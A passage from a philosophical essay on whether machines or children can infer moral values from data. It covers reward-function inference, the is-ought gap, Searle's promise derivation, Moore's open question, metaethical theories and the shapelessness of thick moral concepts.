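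Perhaps an observer could avoid such assumptions by examining how a person reaches a decision as well as what she does. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a full house, kings and tens, and only the two remaining tens would beat her. Bob has been betting as if he holds them. Alice calls. She may want the money and be relying on the odds, which favour her, or she may love Bob, want him to win, and believe from his confidence that he will. The call fits both reward functions, even though they are exact opposites in this hand. If Alice were a computer program, an observer could read her code to see whether she estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner. But that works only if the parts of the program labelled "cards" and "Bob" stand for the cards and Bob. Brains have no such labels, so a neuroscientist would have to work out what each signal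 represents before saying what Alice wanted.

Advertising raises the same difficulty on a larger scale. Suppose a company shows people manipulative advertisements, sees them buy the product and concludes that they like it. On one account, the advertisements gave people a new desire, which they rationally satisfied. On another, people's desires stayed the same and the advertisements got them to act against those desires. Both accounts fit the same sales figures, so anyone who treats purchases as a record of what people value has to choose between them, and the choice affects whether they judge that the company helped or wronged its customers.

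### How wrong the assumptions may be

No assumption about human rationality is exactly true, so it matters how wrong an assumption can be before the inference fails. In their 2023 paper, Skalse and Abate examined the three models of behaviour that researchers use most. In the optimality model, people always take a best action. The second model, noisy rationality, is the one applied above to the woman with the food. In the third, maximal causal entropy, people trade reward against keeping their behaviour as random as possible. For each model, Skalse and Abate worked out how far a person can depart from it before the inferred reward function would lead to different behaviour from the true one. They assumed unlimited data, so the errors they describe do not come from small samples.

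The optimality model fails if a person's behaviour departs from it at all. Noisy rationality is much more robust, because it still identifies the best behaviour if her mistakes follow a different pattern from the one it assumes, as long as she takes every action sometimes and the best ones most often. If the woman with the food did what she wanted only six times in ten, seeing her share ten times would still favour the sharer over the hoarder by about 58 to 1. But what people do most often isn't always what they most want. A smoker who would rather stop, but lights up nineteen times for every time he resists, breaks the condition. An observer who relied on it would infer that he prefers smoking to being free of it. If the observer also wants to know how a person ranks all the possible courses of action, the model can be wrong only about the amount of noise.

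All three models fail if they rest on a mistake about how a person discounts the future, meaning how much less a benefit is worth to her for each period of delay. Suppose a man can give his neighbour 100 euros for a roof today or put the money in an account and give her 110 next year, and he gives it today. An observer who assumes that he counts next year's benefits at 95 per cent of their value will calculate that waiting was worth 104.50 to him, and will conclude that he wanted something besides his neighbour's good, such as being thanked now. But if he really counts next year's benefits at 85 per cent, waiting was worth only 93.50, and concern for the neighbour explains the gift completely.

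The models also fail if the observer is wrong about what actions lead to. A mother who gives her feverish child a useless remedy may look indifferent to an observer who assumes she knows it is useless.

These results require the inferred reward function to produce exactly the same best behaviour as the true one. Under a less strict test, a nearly correct discount rate might still lead to a nearly correct account of someone's values. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, therefore measured the distance between the two reward functions, counting it as zero when both rank every policy in the same order. They found that even a very mild error in the model of behaviour can lead to a very large error in the inferred reward function, so a nearly correct model is not enough to be confident about what people want. This is a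 mathematical result, which establishes that such errors are possible but not how often people make them when judging each other.

### How a child learns what others value

Children seem to infer people's values from their behaviour with little data and no mathematics. *Learning a commonsense moral theory* (Kleiman-Weiner, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2017) models how they might do it. In the model, each person gives some weight to other people's welfare as well as her own, and the weight depends on how they are related. The model uses six principles, which concern oneself, kin, one's own group, everybody, people one exchanges favours with, and members of a wider circle of cooperators. The child watches what people do and infers how much weight they give to each principle.

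For example, suppose an aunt gives up 5 units of welfare so that her niece can gain 15. If she chose what she valued more, she weights her niece's welfare at more than a third of her own. If she then refuses the same trade for a stranger, she weights the stranger's welfare at less than a third of her own. Because the weights depend on relationships, a child who learns that the aunt favours her kin can predict how she will treat a nephew the child has never seen. In the model, members of a group are also likely to have similar weights, so a child who watches one member learns something about the others.

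Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues tested the model on a simulated society of 20 people in two groups. The learner saw mostly the choices of its own relatives and group. It soon inferred their weights accurately, but its estimates for the other group remained uncertain. It was slower and less accurate at identifying which individuals were exchanging favours, because few pairs did so.

The learner started with information about who was related to whom and who belonged to which group, along with the six principles and the assumption of noisy rationality. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues regard the capacity and inclination to give some weight to other people's welfare as part of a universal human core, which a child doesn't need to infer. The simulated people also chose in the noisily rational way that the learner assumed. The simulations therefore show that a learner can recover moral weights from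 scattered observations when its assumptions are right. They don't show how well it would do with real relatives, who are irrational in other ways.

Inferring what the aunt values doesn't give the child any values of her own. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues make two further assumptions about what a learner does with the evidence: that the child adopts the values of the people she cares about, starting with whoever looks after her, and that she adjusts her principles when they conflict with her feelings for particular people.

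In *Is Morality a Gadget?* (2019), the psychologist Cecilia Heyes objects that researchers have been too ready to treat moral capacities as innate. A 2007 study reported that infants under a year old preferred a shape that had helped another shape up a hill to one that had pushed it down. Five years passed before anyone pointed out that the helped shape also bounced at the top, and that the infants may simply have liked the bouncing. Other laboratories have found the preference in only 37 per cent of their experiments. These problems weaken one of the best-known reasons for building a concern for others into the model, though they don't show that infants lack any such concern.

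Heyes also distinguishes learning *about* other people from learning *from* them. A child learns about people when she learns to recognise faces by seeing them, and she would learn just as well if the people she saw couldn't recognise faces themselves. Learning to read aloud is learning from people, because she needs to hear readers whose skill makes the sounds match the words on the page, so what she acquires depends on what they know. Heyes complains that Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues blur this distinction. They also set aside explicit moral teaching as rare, citing a single study of two children, though they suggest that a future version could learn from statements such as "Family comes first!"

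The distinction between learning about someone and learning from them separates two kinds of data that defenders of data-driven ethics tend to group together. A learner can learn about the woman from ten films of her sharing food. It might learn to share in the same circumstances even if she shared only from habit. Heyes makes this point about children who see adults bow to their elders. The children could work out whom to bow to, and even come to see bowing as a mark of respect, from adults who bow only to get what they want. But if a child snatches the food and the woman winces because she thinks snatching is wrong, the child can learn from her, whether or not she intends to teach. In Heyes's phrase, norms "leak out" of the people who hold them through their emotional reactions.

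Armstrong and Mindermann's problem also arises when learning from others, even though the woman's reaction already contains her judgement. A learner that took winces for approval and smiles for disapproval would come away from the same childhood with the opposite morality. Heyes answers that a young child doesn't need to interpret the reaction. Approval can work on her as food works on a rat, by making her more likely to repeat what she did. Something in the child then determines whether a reaction encourages or discourages her behaviour before she has any theory about what other people want.

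Heyes describes an experiment in which adults played a game that paired other people's smiles with their own grimaces, and other people's grimaces with their own smiles. After only 16 trials, they were more likely than other people to grimace at a smile. If experience can reverse a response like that in adults, children may also learn much of it, starting with little more than a capacity for pleasure and distress and a tendency to associate things that occur together. A machine that learns from human reactions has neither until an engineer decides which reactions will count as rewards.

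## From what people value to what is right

Suppose an investigator in the town where people hand envelopes to officials has solved every problem of interpretation. She knows that the envelopes contain payments for quicker permits, and what the people who pay want and believe. Even if she also finds that 90 per cent of the society approves of the practice, she still has to ask whether it is right. Marshall writes in *Kant's derivation of the moral "ought" from a metaphysical "is"* that perhaps the most widely accepted claim in contemporary metaethics is that an important gap separates what is from what ought to be, though philosophers agree on little about the nature of the gap.

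In his *Treatise of Human Nature*, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher David Hume complained about the moral writers he had read. They would begin by proving that God exists or describing human affairs, in sentences that used the word *is*. Then, without notice, they would use *ought* in every sentence. Hume thought that *ought* expressed "some new relation or affirmation", so the writers had to explain how they could deduce it from claims of an entirely different kind.

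Applied to records of what people approve, Hume's complaint becomes the following argument:

1. The data are descriptive. They consist of facts about what people do, approve of and write.
2. No valid argument leads from wholly descriptive premises to a substantive normative conclusion. (An argument is valid if its conclusion cannot be false when its premises are true.)
3. A valid argument from the data to a moral verdict therefore needs a linking premise.
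4. The linking premise is itself normative, so the data alone do not supply it.

A second survey asking whether majority approval makes a practice right would not supply the premise linking approval to rightness, because its result would be another fact about opinion. Kim and colleagues accept this kind of argument and propose combining facts learned from data with ethical principles from another source.

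Boyles (2024) goes further in *Can't Bottom-up Artificial Moral Agents Make Moral Judgements?*, arguing that machines that learn morality from their surroundings collect only facts, so their apparent moral judgements have no proper grounding. If this meant that such machines could not make genuine moral judgements, the same would be true of children, who also learn from what they see and hear. Hume's argument is about what justifies a moral judgement. A child can correctly judge that it is wrong to kick the dog without ever having thought about premises that link facts to values.

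Data can contain moral judgements and still be descriptive. The philosopher Karl Popper, quoted in Flew's *On Not Deriving "Ought" from "Is"* (1964), wrote that people's agreement with the norm against stealing is a sociological fact, but that the norm is not a fact. Similarly, a newspaper archive will have thousands of sentences like "Bribery is wrong," and these show that journalists have called bribery wrong. A reader who concludes that bribery is wrong is relying on a linking premise, "These journalists are usually right about morality." That premise may be a good one. People often have reason to trust someone else's moral judgement, but they need more than the knowledge of what she thinks.

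### Valid arguments that cross the gap

The claim about valid arguments is false if one takes it at its simplest, as a ban on every argument from an *is* to an *ought*. The New Zealand logician Arthur Prior showed this in 1960 with three counterexamples, which Singer (2015), in *Mind the Is-Ought Gap*, sets out:

- Tea-drinking is common in England. Therefore either tea-drinking is common in England or all New Zealanders ought to be shot.
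- No man is over 20 feet high. Therefore no man over 20 feet high ought to sit in an ordinary chair.
- Undertakers are church officers. Therefore if church officers ought to be reverent, undertakers ought to be reverent.

All three are valid. The argument about tea works because "either A or B" is true whenever A is true.

Prior argued that we can derive a normative conclusion from descriptive premises however we classify the sentence about tea and New Zealanders. If it is normative, the original argument already does this. If it is descriptive, we can combine it with another descriptive premise, "Tea-drinking is not common in England", and conclude that all New Zealanders ought to be shot, which is certainly normative. The same method works with any other pair of sentences, and Chen (2021), in *The is-ought gap and the substitution criterion*, writes that it appears to break the ban on deriving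 an ought from an is "in every possible instance".

Still, Prior's arguments give no guidance on how to treat anyone. Philosophers have therefore tried to restate the gap between *is* and *ought* so that his examples don't count against it but the arguments that worried Hume are still ruled out. Prior noticed that his first two arguments stay valid if *ought* is replaced with *want*, so their validity doesn't depend on what *ought* means. In *Hume on Is and Ought*, Pigden builds a general defence on this observation. He holds that the conclusion of a valid argument can contain nothing that was absent from the premises, unless it can be replaced in this way without making the argument invalid. Hume's readers would have accepted a principle like this as a commonplace of logic, which may be why Hume didn't argue for it. Singer objects that Pigden's defence leaves no room for an informative logic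 of obligation. Such a logic might include the law that whatever ought to be so is permissible, and a law of logic follows from any premises, including factual ones.

Another repair limits the ban to simple conclusions of the form "So-and-so ought to do this." Singer rejects it for two reasons. It would allow an argument from plain facts to "Either Jane ought to eat tomato soup or Ange ought to buy garlic bread," which is a substantive claim about what ought to happen. It would also still face a counterexample that uses an invented verb. If *flurg* means doing something that one ought not to do in front of children, then "Lauren is in front of children" entails "Lauren ought not to flurg." The argument is valid and its conclusion is simple, but Lauren learns nothing from it about which acts to avoid.

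In Singer's own version, no valid argument leads from descriptive premises to a *relevantly* normative conclusion, one that limits what ought to be done in the situations the premises describe. Prior's conclusion about New Zealanders limits what ought to be done only if the English don't drink much tea, and his premise is that they do.

To prove his version, Singer represents each claim as the set of pairs ⟨*w*, *n*⟩ on which it is true, where *w* is a way the world might be and *n* is a complete normative standard. A descriptive claim is *norm-invariant*, meaning that if it is true in a world on one standard, it is true in that world on every standard. Two worlds and two standards are enough to represent Prior's example.

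| World and standard | Premise: tea-drinking is common | Conclusion: tea-drinking is common, or New Zealanders ought to be shot | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tea common; standard demands shooting | True | True | True |
| Tea common; standard forbids shooting | True | True | True |
| Tea rare; standard demands shooting | False | True | False |
| Tea rare; standard forbids shooting | False | False | False |

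The conclusion alone depends on the standard in the world where tea is rare, but the conjunction of the premise and the conclusion doesn't depend on the standard in any world. Singer's theorem generalises this result. If descriptive premises *P*₁, …, *P*ₖ can all be true together and they entail *C*, then *P*₁ ∧ … ∧ *P*ₖ ∧ *C* is norm-invariant. Because the argument is valid, *C* is true on every pair on which the premises are all true, so adding *C* to the premises removes no pairs. The full conjunction is therefore true on the same pairs as the conjunction of the premises, which is already norm-invariant.

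Singer applies this to Rachel, who can't decide whether she ought to give to charity. Her indecision amounts to keeping open at least two pairs, one whose standard calls for her to give and one whose standard lets her keep the money. No valid argument from facts she already accepts can remove either pair. The investigator is in a similar position, because the 90 per cent finding is compatible both with a standard that permits whatever most people approve of and with one that forbids every payment for an official favour. If the investigator was undecided between these standards before the survey, the finding gives her no logical ground for choosing one.

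The proof assumes that a world can be paired with any standard. Someone who thinks that *right* means "approved by most people" will deny that any possible standard condemns what most people approve. Singer addresses this in a note, where he says that philosophers who take the standard to be part of the world must either admit impossible worlds or allow that the other facts leave the standard open. Woods and Maguire, in *Model Theory, Hume's Dictum, and the Priority of Ethical Theory*, object that accounts like his interfere with substantive debates about the nature of the ethical. The theorem shows what follows if the facts leave the standard open, but whether they do is a question for moral philosophy rather than logic.

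Hume's gap is also less unusual than it seems. *Barriers to Consequence* (Russell and Restall 2010) compares it with two others: no set of particular facts entails a universal claim, and no set of facts about the past entails a claim about the future. Prior's trick works against these barriers too. "This swan is white" entails "Either this swan is white or all swans are white," but nobody concludes that one swan can prove a generalisation. Gillian Russell's later book, *Barriers to Entailment* (2023), argues that the case for Hume's gap is as strong as the case for the others. The comparison helps defenders of the gap, but it also helps their opponents, because scientists reach universal laws and predictions from particular observations of the past without deducing them.

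### Searle's promise

The American philosopher John Searle (1964), in *How to Derive "Ought" from "Is"*, offered a counterexample that does lead to a substantive conclusion. It has five steps:

1. Jones says to Smith, "I hereby promise to pay you, Smith, five dollars."
2. Jones has promised to pay Smith five dollars.
3. Jones has placed himself under an obligation to pay.
4. Jones is under an obligation to pay.
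5. Jones ought to pay.

Searle gets from the words to the promise by adding that the conditions for promising are met, such as that Jones speaks English, is serious and isn't acting in a play. He takes these to be ordinary empirical conditions. The other steps depend on what the words mean, since to promise is by definition to undertake an obligation. Because circumstances can cancel or outweigh an obligation, Searle also adds that other things are equal, meaning that nobody has an actual reason to think Jones is released. If a critic says this condition is really evaluative, Searle is willing to move it into the conclusion, because "Other things being equal, Jones ought to pay" is still an *ought*.

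The derivation resembles Anscombe's account of how a customer comes to owe the grocer money. Searle's critics have mostly asked whether the institution of promising already contains norms. Sikora (1975) grants that anyone who has promised has at least some obligation to keep the promise, but denies that one can establish on purely factual grounds that he promised. Flew thinks the norm enters when we use the word *promise* without reservation, and he compares it with *infidel*. A person may meet believers' factual conditions for using that word, and an outsider can report that they call him an infidel without agreeing that there is anything wrong with him. An outsider can likewise report that Jones did what a community calls promising, but has to accept the institution to conclude that Jones ought to pay.

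Searle had foreseen part of this objection. He agreed that an anthropologist could restate every step of his argument as a report that Jones did what his community calls promising and that, according to the community, he ought to pay. Searle replied, correctly, that this weaker argument does not show anything wrong with the original. But his reply is of little use to data-driven ethics, because records can support only the anthropologist's version. A million observations of people making promises and blaming those who break them will establish what the community requires of Jones. An observer who then says in her own voice that he ought to pay is joining the community in requiring it.

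Tsohatzidis (2020), in *Searle's derivation of promissory obligation*, points out that Searle later came to believe that language is an institution and that all institutional facts involve rights or obligations. If so, even the statement that Jones uttered an English sentence is partly normative, and Searle's derivation of an *ought* no longer starts from a pure *is*.

*Collective Acceptance and the Is-Ought Argument* (Hindriks, 2012) reconstructs the argument from "is" to "ought" using money as an example. In the United States, a piece of paper issued by the Federal Reserve is money, and because it is legal tender, a creditor must accept it in payment of a debt. The paper has this status because people collectively accept that it does. The general principle is (In *G*, *p*) ↔ CA_*G*(*p*), which means that a rule *p* is in force in a group *G* if and only if the group collectively accepts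 *p*. It holds only for institutions, since a group can't make reindeer fly by accepting that they do. Hindriks finds the argument valid and thinks its success depends on whether collective acceptance can create obligations without a moral principle. Margaret Gilbert has argued that it can, and that such obligations are social rather than moral. Michael Bratman has argued that shared intentions create an obligation only in combination with the value of being able to rely on one another.

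The town shows why the distinction between social and moral obligations matters. Its officials and builders might accept a rule that an official who keeps a builder's envelope must approve the builder's plans. When an official keeps one, it follows by steps like Searle's that he is obliged to approve the plans, and if Gilbert is right, the builder may have a real complaint if the official refuses. But the neighbours whose houses the new building will darken never accepted the rule. They can admit that it exists and still ask why it should count for anything. Searle himself separates questions asked within an institution, such as whether Jones should keep his promise, from questions about whether people ought to have the institution. His derivation, if it succeeds, answers only the first kind. We can therefore learn from records what obligations people have under an institution, which is more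 than Hume's argument suggests, but moral criticism is often directed at the institution itself.

### Moore's open question

Pigden notes that a definition can connect a fact to a conclusion when logic alone does not. "Fritz is a bachelor" does not entail "Fritz has no wife" by its logical form, but the conclusion follows once we add that a bachelor is a man without a wife. If *right* were defined this way in terms of approval, the linking premise would be true by definition, and the investigator's survey would be enough to establish what is right.

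The Cambridge philosopher G. E. Moore argued in *Principia Ethica* (1903) that no such definition of *good* could succeed, because one can always sensibly ask whether a thing that fits the definition is good. A person who understands every word can still ask, "Most people approve of this, but is it good?" Anyone who asks whether a bachelor has a wife, by contrast, has not understood the word *bachelor*. Moore inferred that goodness is a simple property, distinct from approval, pleasure and any other property a scientist might study.

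The usual reply is that Moore's test shows only that the two concepts are different. Before anyone knew the chemistry of water, people could use the word *water* correctly without knowing what water was made of, even though it was H₂O. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Concepts* puts it, the concepts of water and H₂O plausibly apply to the same things though neither is encoded in the other. Rightness might similarly be a natural property, such as a tendency to promote human flourishing, even if nobody could discover this by reflecting on the word *right*.

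The reply shows that such an identity is possible, but does not give anyone a reason to accept a particular one. Chemists decomposed water and found that its composition explained its behaviour. Philosophers who identify rightness with a natural property need something comparable. Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons raised a further difficulty in the early 1990s. In their example, one society uses *right* in response to whatever increases welfare, and another uses it in response to whatever respects certain duties. If *right* worked like *water*, travellers between the two should conclude that the societies use one word for two different things, and stop arguing. It seems more natural to say that the societies disagree about what is right. A naturalist can answer that both are trying to pick out the same property and one is mistaken, but must then explain what makes it the same property.

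Hume's gap leaves more room for data than it seems to when people confuse it with Moore's argument, as they often do. Hume did not believe that moral words were indefinable. As Pigden shows, he defined a virtue as a quality that gives a spectator a pleasing feeling of approval, and held that people are disposed to approve of much the same things when neither misinformation nor self-interest gets in the way. With this definition as a linking premise, he thought, one could use observation to investigate what people approve of as "a plain matter of fact".

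### Evidence that falls short of proof

Most of what people know can't be deduced from their evidence. A jury may know from footprints that the accused was in the house, even though the footprints don't entail it. *Is, Ought, and the Regress Argument* uses this point against a common reading of Hume, and argues that beliefs about non-moral facts can by themselves justify moral beliefs. Even if no non-moral fact entails that the payments are wrong, some such facts might give us good reason to think they are.

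This objection is serious because the four-step argument assumes that we can establish a verdict only by deducing it. Singer limits his proof to deduction, and he doubts that any fully general gap holds for other reasoning. Somebody could, after all, write down a non-deductive rule that permits us to infer "Rachel ought to give to charity" from "Snow is white." But the objection leaves out something the example also shows, which is that we need a reason to use one rule of inference rather than another.

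Approval is evidence that a practice is right only if people are more likely to approve of it when it is right than when it is wrong. Suppose the investigator starts with no opinion and puts the chance that the payments are right at one half. If she thinks a society has an 80 per cent chance of approving a practice that is right and a 20 per cent chance of approving one that is wrong, the approval found in the survey should raise her estimate to 80 per cent. If she thinks people approve of whatever they are used to, and puts both chances at 80 per cent, her estimate should stay at one half. If she thinks majorities are especially likely to approve of practices that unfairly benefit them, her estimate should fall.

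The survey supplies none of these figures. She could estimate them by checking how often societies have approved of practices that were right, but she would first need a list of such practices. She therefore still needs the linking premise, now as a claim about how reliable people's approval is. This need not make her sceptical, because she can start her list with a few judgements she doesn't seriously doubt, such as that it is wrong to torture someone for amusement, and use them to test the rest. But those are moral judgements that she has to bring to the data.

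The philosopher Gilbert Harman argued in *The Nature of Morality* (1977) that moral observations are not evidence for moral facts in the way that scientific observations are evidence for physical ones. In his example, someone rounds a corner as some children pour petrol on a cat and set it alight, and she sees at once that this is wrong. Harman compared her with a physicist who sees a trail of vapour in a cloud chamber and thinks, "There goes a proton." Both react at once, and both rely on a theory they learned earlier. But the best explanation of what the physicist saw includes a proton that made the trail. To explain why the passer-by thought the children were doing wrong, Harman held, we need to mention the children, the cat, and her upbringing and sensibility, but we don't need to assume that the act really was wrong.

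Nicholas Sturgeon replied in *Moral Explanations* (1985) by asking what would have happened if the act had not been wrong. The act was wrong because the children were causing an animal great pain for fun. For it not to have been wrong, they would have had to be doing something else, such as burning a toy, and the passer-by would then not have thought it wrong. So the wrongness of the act seems to help explain her belief. Harman wants us to imagine the children doing exactly the same thing to the cat without its being wrong. Sturgeon answered that this is impossible if cruelty of this kind is wrong. Someone who insists on imagining it is already assuming that our moral beliefs may be entirely mistaken. By the same method, a sceptic about physics could imagine the same trail of vapour with no proton.

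Sturgeon also pointed out that people use moral facts to explain events all the time. He quoted a historian's account of Midshipman Woodworth, who was in charge of rescuing starving travellers in the California mountains in the winter of 1846–47. Woodworth made little effort to reach them, and the historian explained this by saying that he was "just no damned good".

Harman later objected that Sturgeon's test was too easy to pass. If no smoke had come from the oven, the dinner would not have burnt, but the smoke didn't burn the dinner. In the same way, wrongness might accompany cruelty without helping to cause anyone's belief. A naturalist can answer this objection if he can show that the act's wrongness is identical to some natural feature of it, such as its cruelty, since cruelty certainly affects observers. This answer relies on the identity claims that Moore's critics still have to defend.

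Neither philosopher won the argument outright, but both relied on the point that people need prior moral beliefs to draw moral conclusions from observations. Sturgeon could say what would have made the act permissible only because he already believed that hurting animals for fun is wrong. His defence is that physicists also interpret observations using background theory, so it is unfair to demand that moralists start with nothing. This is a good defence of moral knowledge, but it does not support the view that moral judgements can come from records with no moral principles supplied in advance.

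### What the same survey shows under six theories

The premises available to link what people value to what is right depend on what morality is. The table uses a hypothetical case in which an accurate survey finds that 90 per cent of a society approves of small payments to officials.

| Theory | Its view of rightness | What follows from the finding |
|---|---|---|
| Metaethical relativism, in a simple version | A practice is right relative to a society if most of its members approve | The payments are right relative to that society. |
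| Ideal-observer theory | A practice is right if a fully informed and impartial observer would approve | Nothing yet. The approval counts as evidence if it would survive full information and impartiality. |
| Naturalist realism | Rightness is a natural property, for example promoting human flourishing | Little. Evidence about the effects of the payments matters more than evidence about opinions. |
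| Non-naturalist realism | Rightness is a real property that no natural science studies | The approval is evidence only if people can recognise rightness fairly reliably. |
| Expressivism | Moral judgements express attitudes or plans and do not primarily describe facts | We learn what attitudes people have. To call the payments right is to take up such an attitude oneself. |
| Error theory | Moral judgements claim to state facts, but there are no such facts | The 90 per cent are mistaken if they think the payments are right, and the rest are mistaken if they think them wrong. |

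Only the simple relativist can go straight from the survey to a verdict, and that verdict holds only for one society. Many relativists instead tie rightness to a society's deeper standards, which its members may misapply. If the townspeople's own code requires officials to treat everyone alike, the 90 per cent may be wrong by their own standards. Both views are distinct from descriptive relativism, the claim that societies differ, which is compatible with every row of the table.

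The theories also disagree about what follows when people learn new facts. Most people might approve of the payments because they think officials earn nothing. If the investigator then published what officials actually earn, approval might fall from 90 per cent to 40. An ideal-observer theorist would discard the earlier figure, because it depended on a false belief. A simple relativist would have to say that the payments were right until the salaries were published. A naturalist who cares about flourishing would say that publishing the salaries did not change how much good or harm the payments did, unless it changed how people behaved.

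Expressivism gives the majority no special authority, even though on this theory there are no independent moral facts for the survey to miss. The investigator can accept the 90 per cent figure, disapprove of the payments and say that they are wrong, without contradicting herself or making a factual mistake. She has learned about other people's attitudes from the survey, but she still has to decide what her own attitude is.

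### Whether data could choose the theory

The gap itself does not favour any of the six. Some philosophers have thought that it supports expressivism, because if moral claims don't state facts, it is no surprise that they don't follow from facts. Pigden objects that there is a simpler explanation, which is that the conclusion of a valid argument contains nothing substantive that was not already in the premises. This is as true of claims about hedgehogs as of claims about duty, and nobody infers from it that claims about hedgehogs express attitudes.

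Psychologists and linguists can collect data that have more bearing on the question, because expressivism and error theory both include claims about what people are doing when they make moral judgements. If speakers treated moral disputes just as they treat disputes about whether olives taste nice, this would count against the error theorist, who thinks people are trying to state facts when they make moral judgements. Treating them like disputes about the height of a mountain would be harder for expressivists to explain, though they have put a lot of work into explaining why talk that expresses attitudes sounds so factual. But a naturalist and an error theorist can agree on every result about how people talk and still disagree about whether there are any moral facts.

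Experiments could also test Hume's belief that informed and unbiased people would mostly approve of the same things. Widespread disagreement among such people would be a problem for an ideal-observer theorist who shared his optimism. Agreement would fit that theorist's view, but a non-naturalist could also take it as a sign that people see moral facts more clearly when they know more. The experimenter would also have to decide who was unbiased. A mother who gives more weight to her own child's illness than to a stranger's is biased according to some moral theories and responding to a real moral reason according to others, so the experiment can't be neutral between them.

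Armstrong and Mindermann described a similar problem for preferences, where several explanations fit all of a person's behaviour and further observation doesn't show which is right. Several moral theories likewise fit everything people do and say about morality, though arguments can still count for or against them. For example, a theory may be inconsistent or have consequences that hardly anyone can accept on reflection. Boyles notes that a machine that learns from its surroundings will meet many ethical outlooks, and asks why it should choose Confucian ethics over utilitarianism, or care ethics over either. How often an outlook appears in the data is a reason to choose it only if one already assumes that frequency matters.

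Not every practical judgement has to wait until philosophers agree. *What Kind of Is-Ought Gap is There and What Kind Ought There Be?* argues that whether to insist on a gap is a practical and strategic matter, and that people may properly settle it differently for different questions. This is sensible advice where everyone concerned accepts the linking premise. When a vet reports that a dog is in severe pain, its owner does not ask her to justify the premise that pain is bad. In the town survey, however, the one person in ten who objects to the payments can accept that the other nine approve, so repeating the figure gives her no reason to change her mind.

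## Whether moral concepts follow a pattern that can be learned

Knowing that cruelty is wrong helps someone judge an action only if they can recognise cruelty. Suppose a man tells a bald man to put his hat back on because the glare is dazzling the drivers. The joke is probably affectionate if they are old friends, but cruel if they are strangers. A defender of data-driven ethics will say that a learner can pick up the difference from enough examples. Some philosophers doubt this because they think the cruel jokes may have nothing in common that a learner could notice without already understanding what is bad about cruelty.

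### Thick and thin concepts

Thick concepts, such as *cruel*, *generous*, *tactful* and *courageous*, both describe and evaluate. Thin concepts, such as *right* and *wrong*, mainly evaluate. If we hear that a colleague did something wrong, we learn hardly anything about what he did, but if we hear that he was cruel, we can infer that somebody suffered. (Geertz's thick description is a different notion. It explains what an act means to people and need not evaluate it.) *Shapelessness and the Thick* (Roberts, 2011) suggests that the difference between thick and thin concepts is one of degree. Almost anything can be good or bad, perhaps only actions can be right or wrong, and only the infliction of suffering can be cruel.

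Knowing that cruelty involves suffering is not enough to identify cruel acts. *Shapelessness in Context*, by Väyrynen, quotes the philosopher Margaret Little, who counted kicking a dog, teasing a sensitive person and forgetting to invite someone to a party as possible ways of being cruel. A spinal tap, in which a doctor pushes a needle into the patient's lower back, may hurt more than any of these, but it isn't cruel. Little's examples don't all involve a wish to hurt either, since the host who forgot the invitation had none. Tact is just as varied. Roberts points out that one can be tactful by slipping away from a conversation or by staying and drawing attention to oneself. Even a rude interruption may be tactful if it stops the speaker from making a blunder.

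### McDowell's outsider

Some philosophers think that analysis can separate a thick concept into a description and a thin evaluation. On the simplest version, an act is tactful if and only if it has some descriptive feature *T* and is good because it has *T*. The usual objection is the disentangling argument, which most writers credit to the philosopher John McDowell:

1. If the descriptive part of a thick concept could always be separated out, it would settle by itself which acts the concept applies to.
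2. An outsider who did not grasp the point of the concept could then discover the descriptive part by observing which acts insiders apply it to.
3. She could go on to predict how insiders would classify new acts.
4. It is not plausible that an outsider could always do this.
5. So the descriptive part cannot always be separated out.

The argument is more convincing about outsiders who don't grasp the point of a concept than about outsiders who grasp that point but don't share it. An atheist can learn which remarks a congregation will call blasphemous. McNaughton and Rawling, in *Naturalism and Normativity*, observe that tin openers are physical objects although physics has no category for them. Someone who knows what tin openers are for can recognise a new design even if she has never wanted to use one.

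Roberts shows that McDowell's own argument was different. McDowell was writing about evaluation in general, thin as well as thick, and his targets were R. M. Hare and J. L. Mackie. As he read them, a person who calls an act cruel detects some ordinary feature of it and adds an attitude. In that case, every evaluative word must correspond to a class of acts that one could identify without evaluating anything. McDowell doubted that there always is such a class. If there isn't, the outsider fails because she is looking for a class that doesn't exist.

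Simon Blackburn gave the name "shapelessness" to the claim that the things a moral concept applies to share no pattern that can be stated without evaluative words. This claim is compatible with supervenience, which most philosophers accept. Supervenience means that there can be no moral difference without some non-moral difference. If one joke about baldness is cruel and another is not, something else about the two occasions must differ, but it doesn't follow that all cruel jokes share a non-moral pattern.

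According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016), even philosophers who believe in moral principles generally agree that a complete list of possible cruel acts, with every non-moral fact about each, would not be a pattern, partly because it would be full of irrelevant detail and would explain nothing. If moral concepts are shapeless, no one could safely shorten the list either. Roberts argues that two acts could then match in all their own non-evaluative features and still differ in tact because of something in their surroundings. Two jokes about bald men might match in wording, tone and company, but one of the men may have lost his hair to chemotherapy. Only a match in the non-evaluative features of the whole world would guarantee the same verdict.

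The outsider's failure would not prove that moral concepts are shapeless, however. Roberts describes a view on which some set of non-evaluative features always makes an act tactful, but the meaning of *tactful* tells us only what sort of features these are, such as those to do with concern for other people's feelings. On this view, the pattern exists, but an outsider would very probably miss it because it is hard to detect. A program with a million examples might find it.

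Those who think that thick concepts can't be taken apart at all have to deny that this pattern exists. Roberts argues that this commits them to a good deal more:

- No particular non-evaluative feature need be present every time the concept applies.
- A feature that makes one act tactful may do nothing for another, or may make it tactless.
- Which features count depends on an evaluation of each case, and nobody can specify them in advance.
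- Calling an act tactful is an evaluation in its own right, rather than a way of calling it good in some respect.

The last commitment implies that a swindler's tact need not be good in any way, although calling him tactful still evaluates him. Roberts does not claim that the whole position is true. She says there is no conclusive argument for or against shapelessness, so anyone who uses shapelessness to show that machines can't learn morality is relying on an open question.

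### When a reason changes sides

Particularism opposes the idea that morality consists of principles, and the British philosopher Jonathan Dancy has defended its most radical version. His main argument starts from holism about reasons, the claim that a consideration that counts in favour of one act may count against another or not count at all. For example, the fact that a remark would be funny is usually a reason to make it, but at a funeral it may be a reason to keep quiet. Particularists also distinguish reasons from the conditions that affect them. An appreciative audience enables a remark's humour to be a reason for making it, a gloomy mood that needs lifting strengthens that reason, and the offence the remark would give may cancel it.

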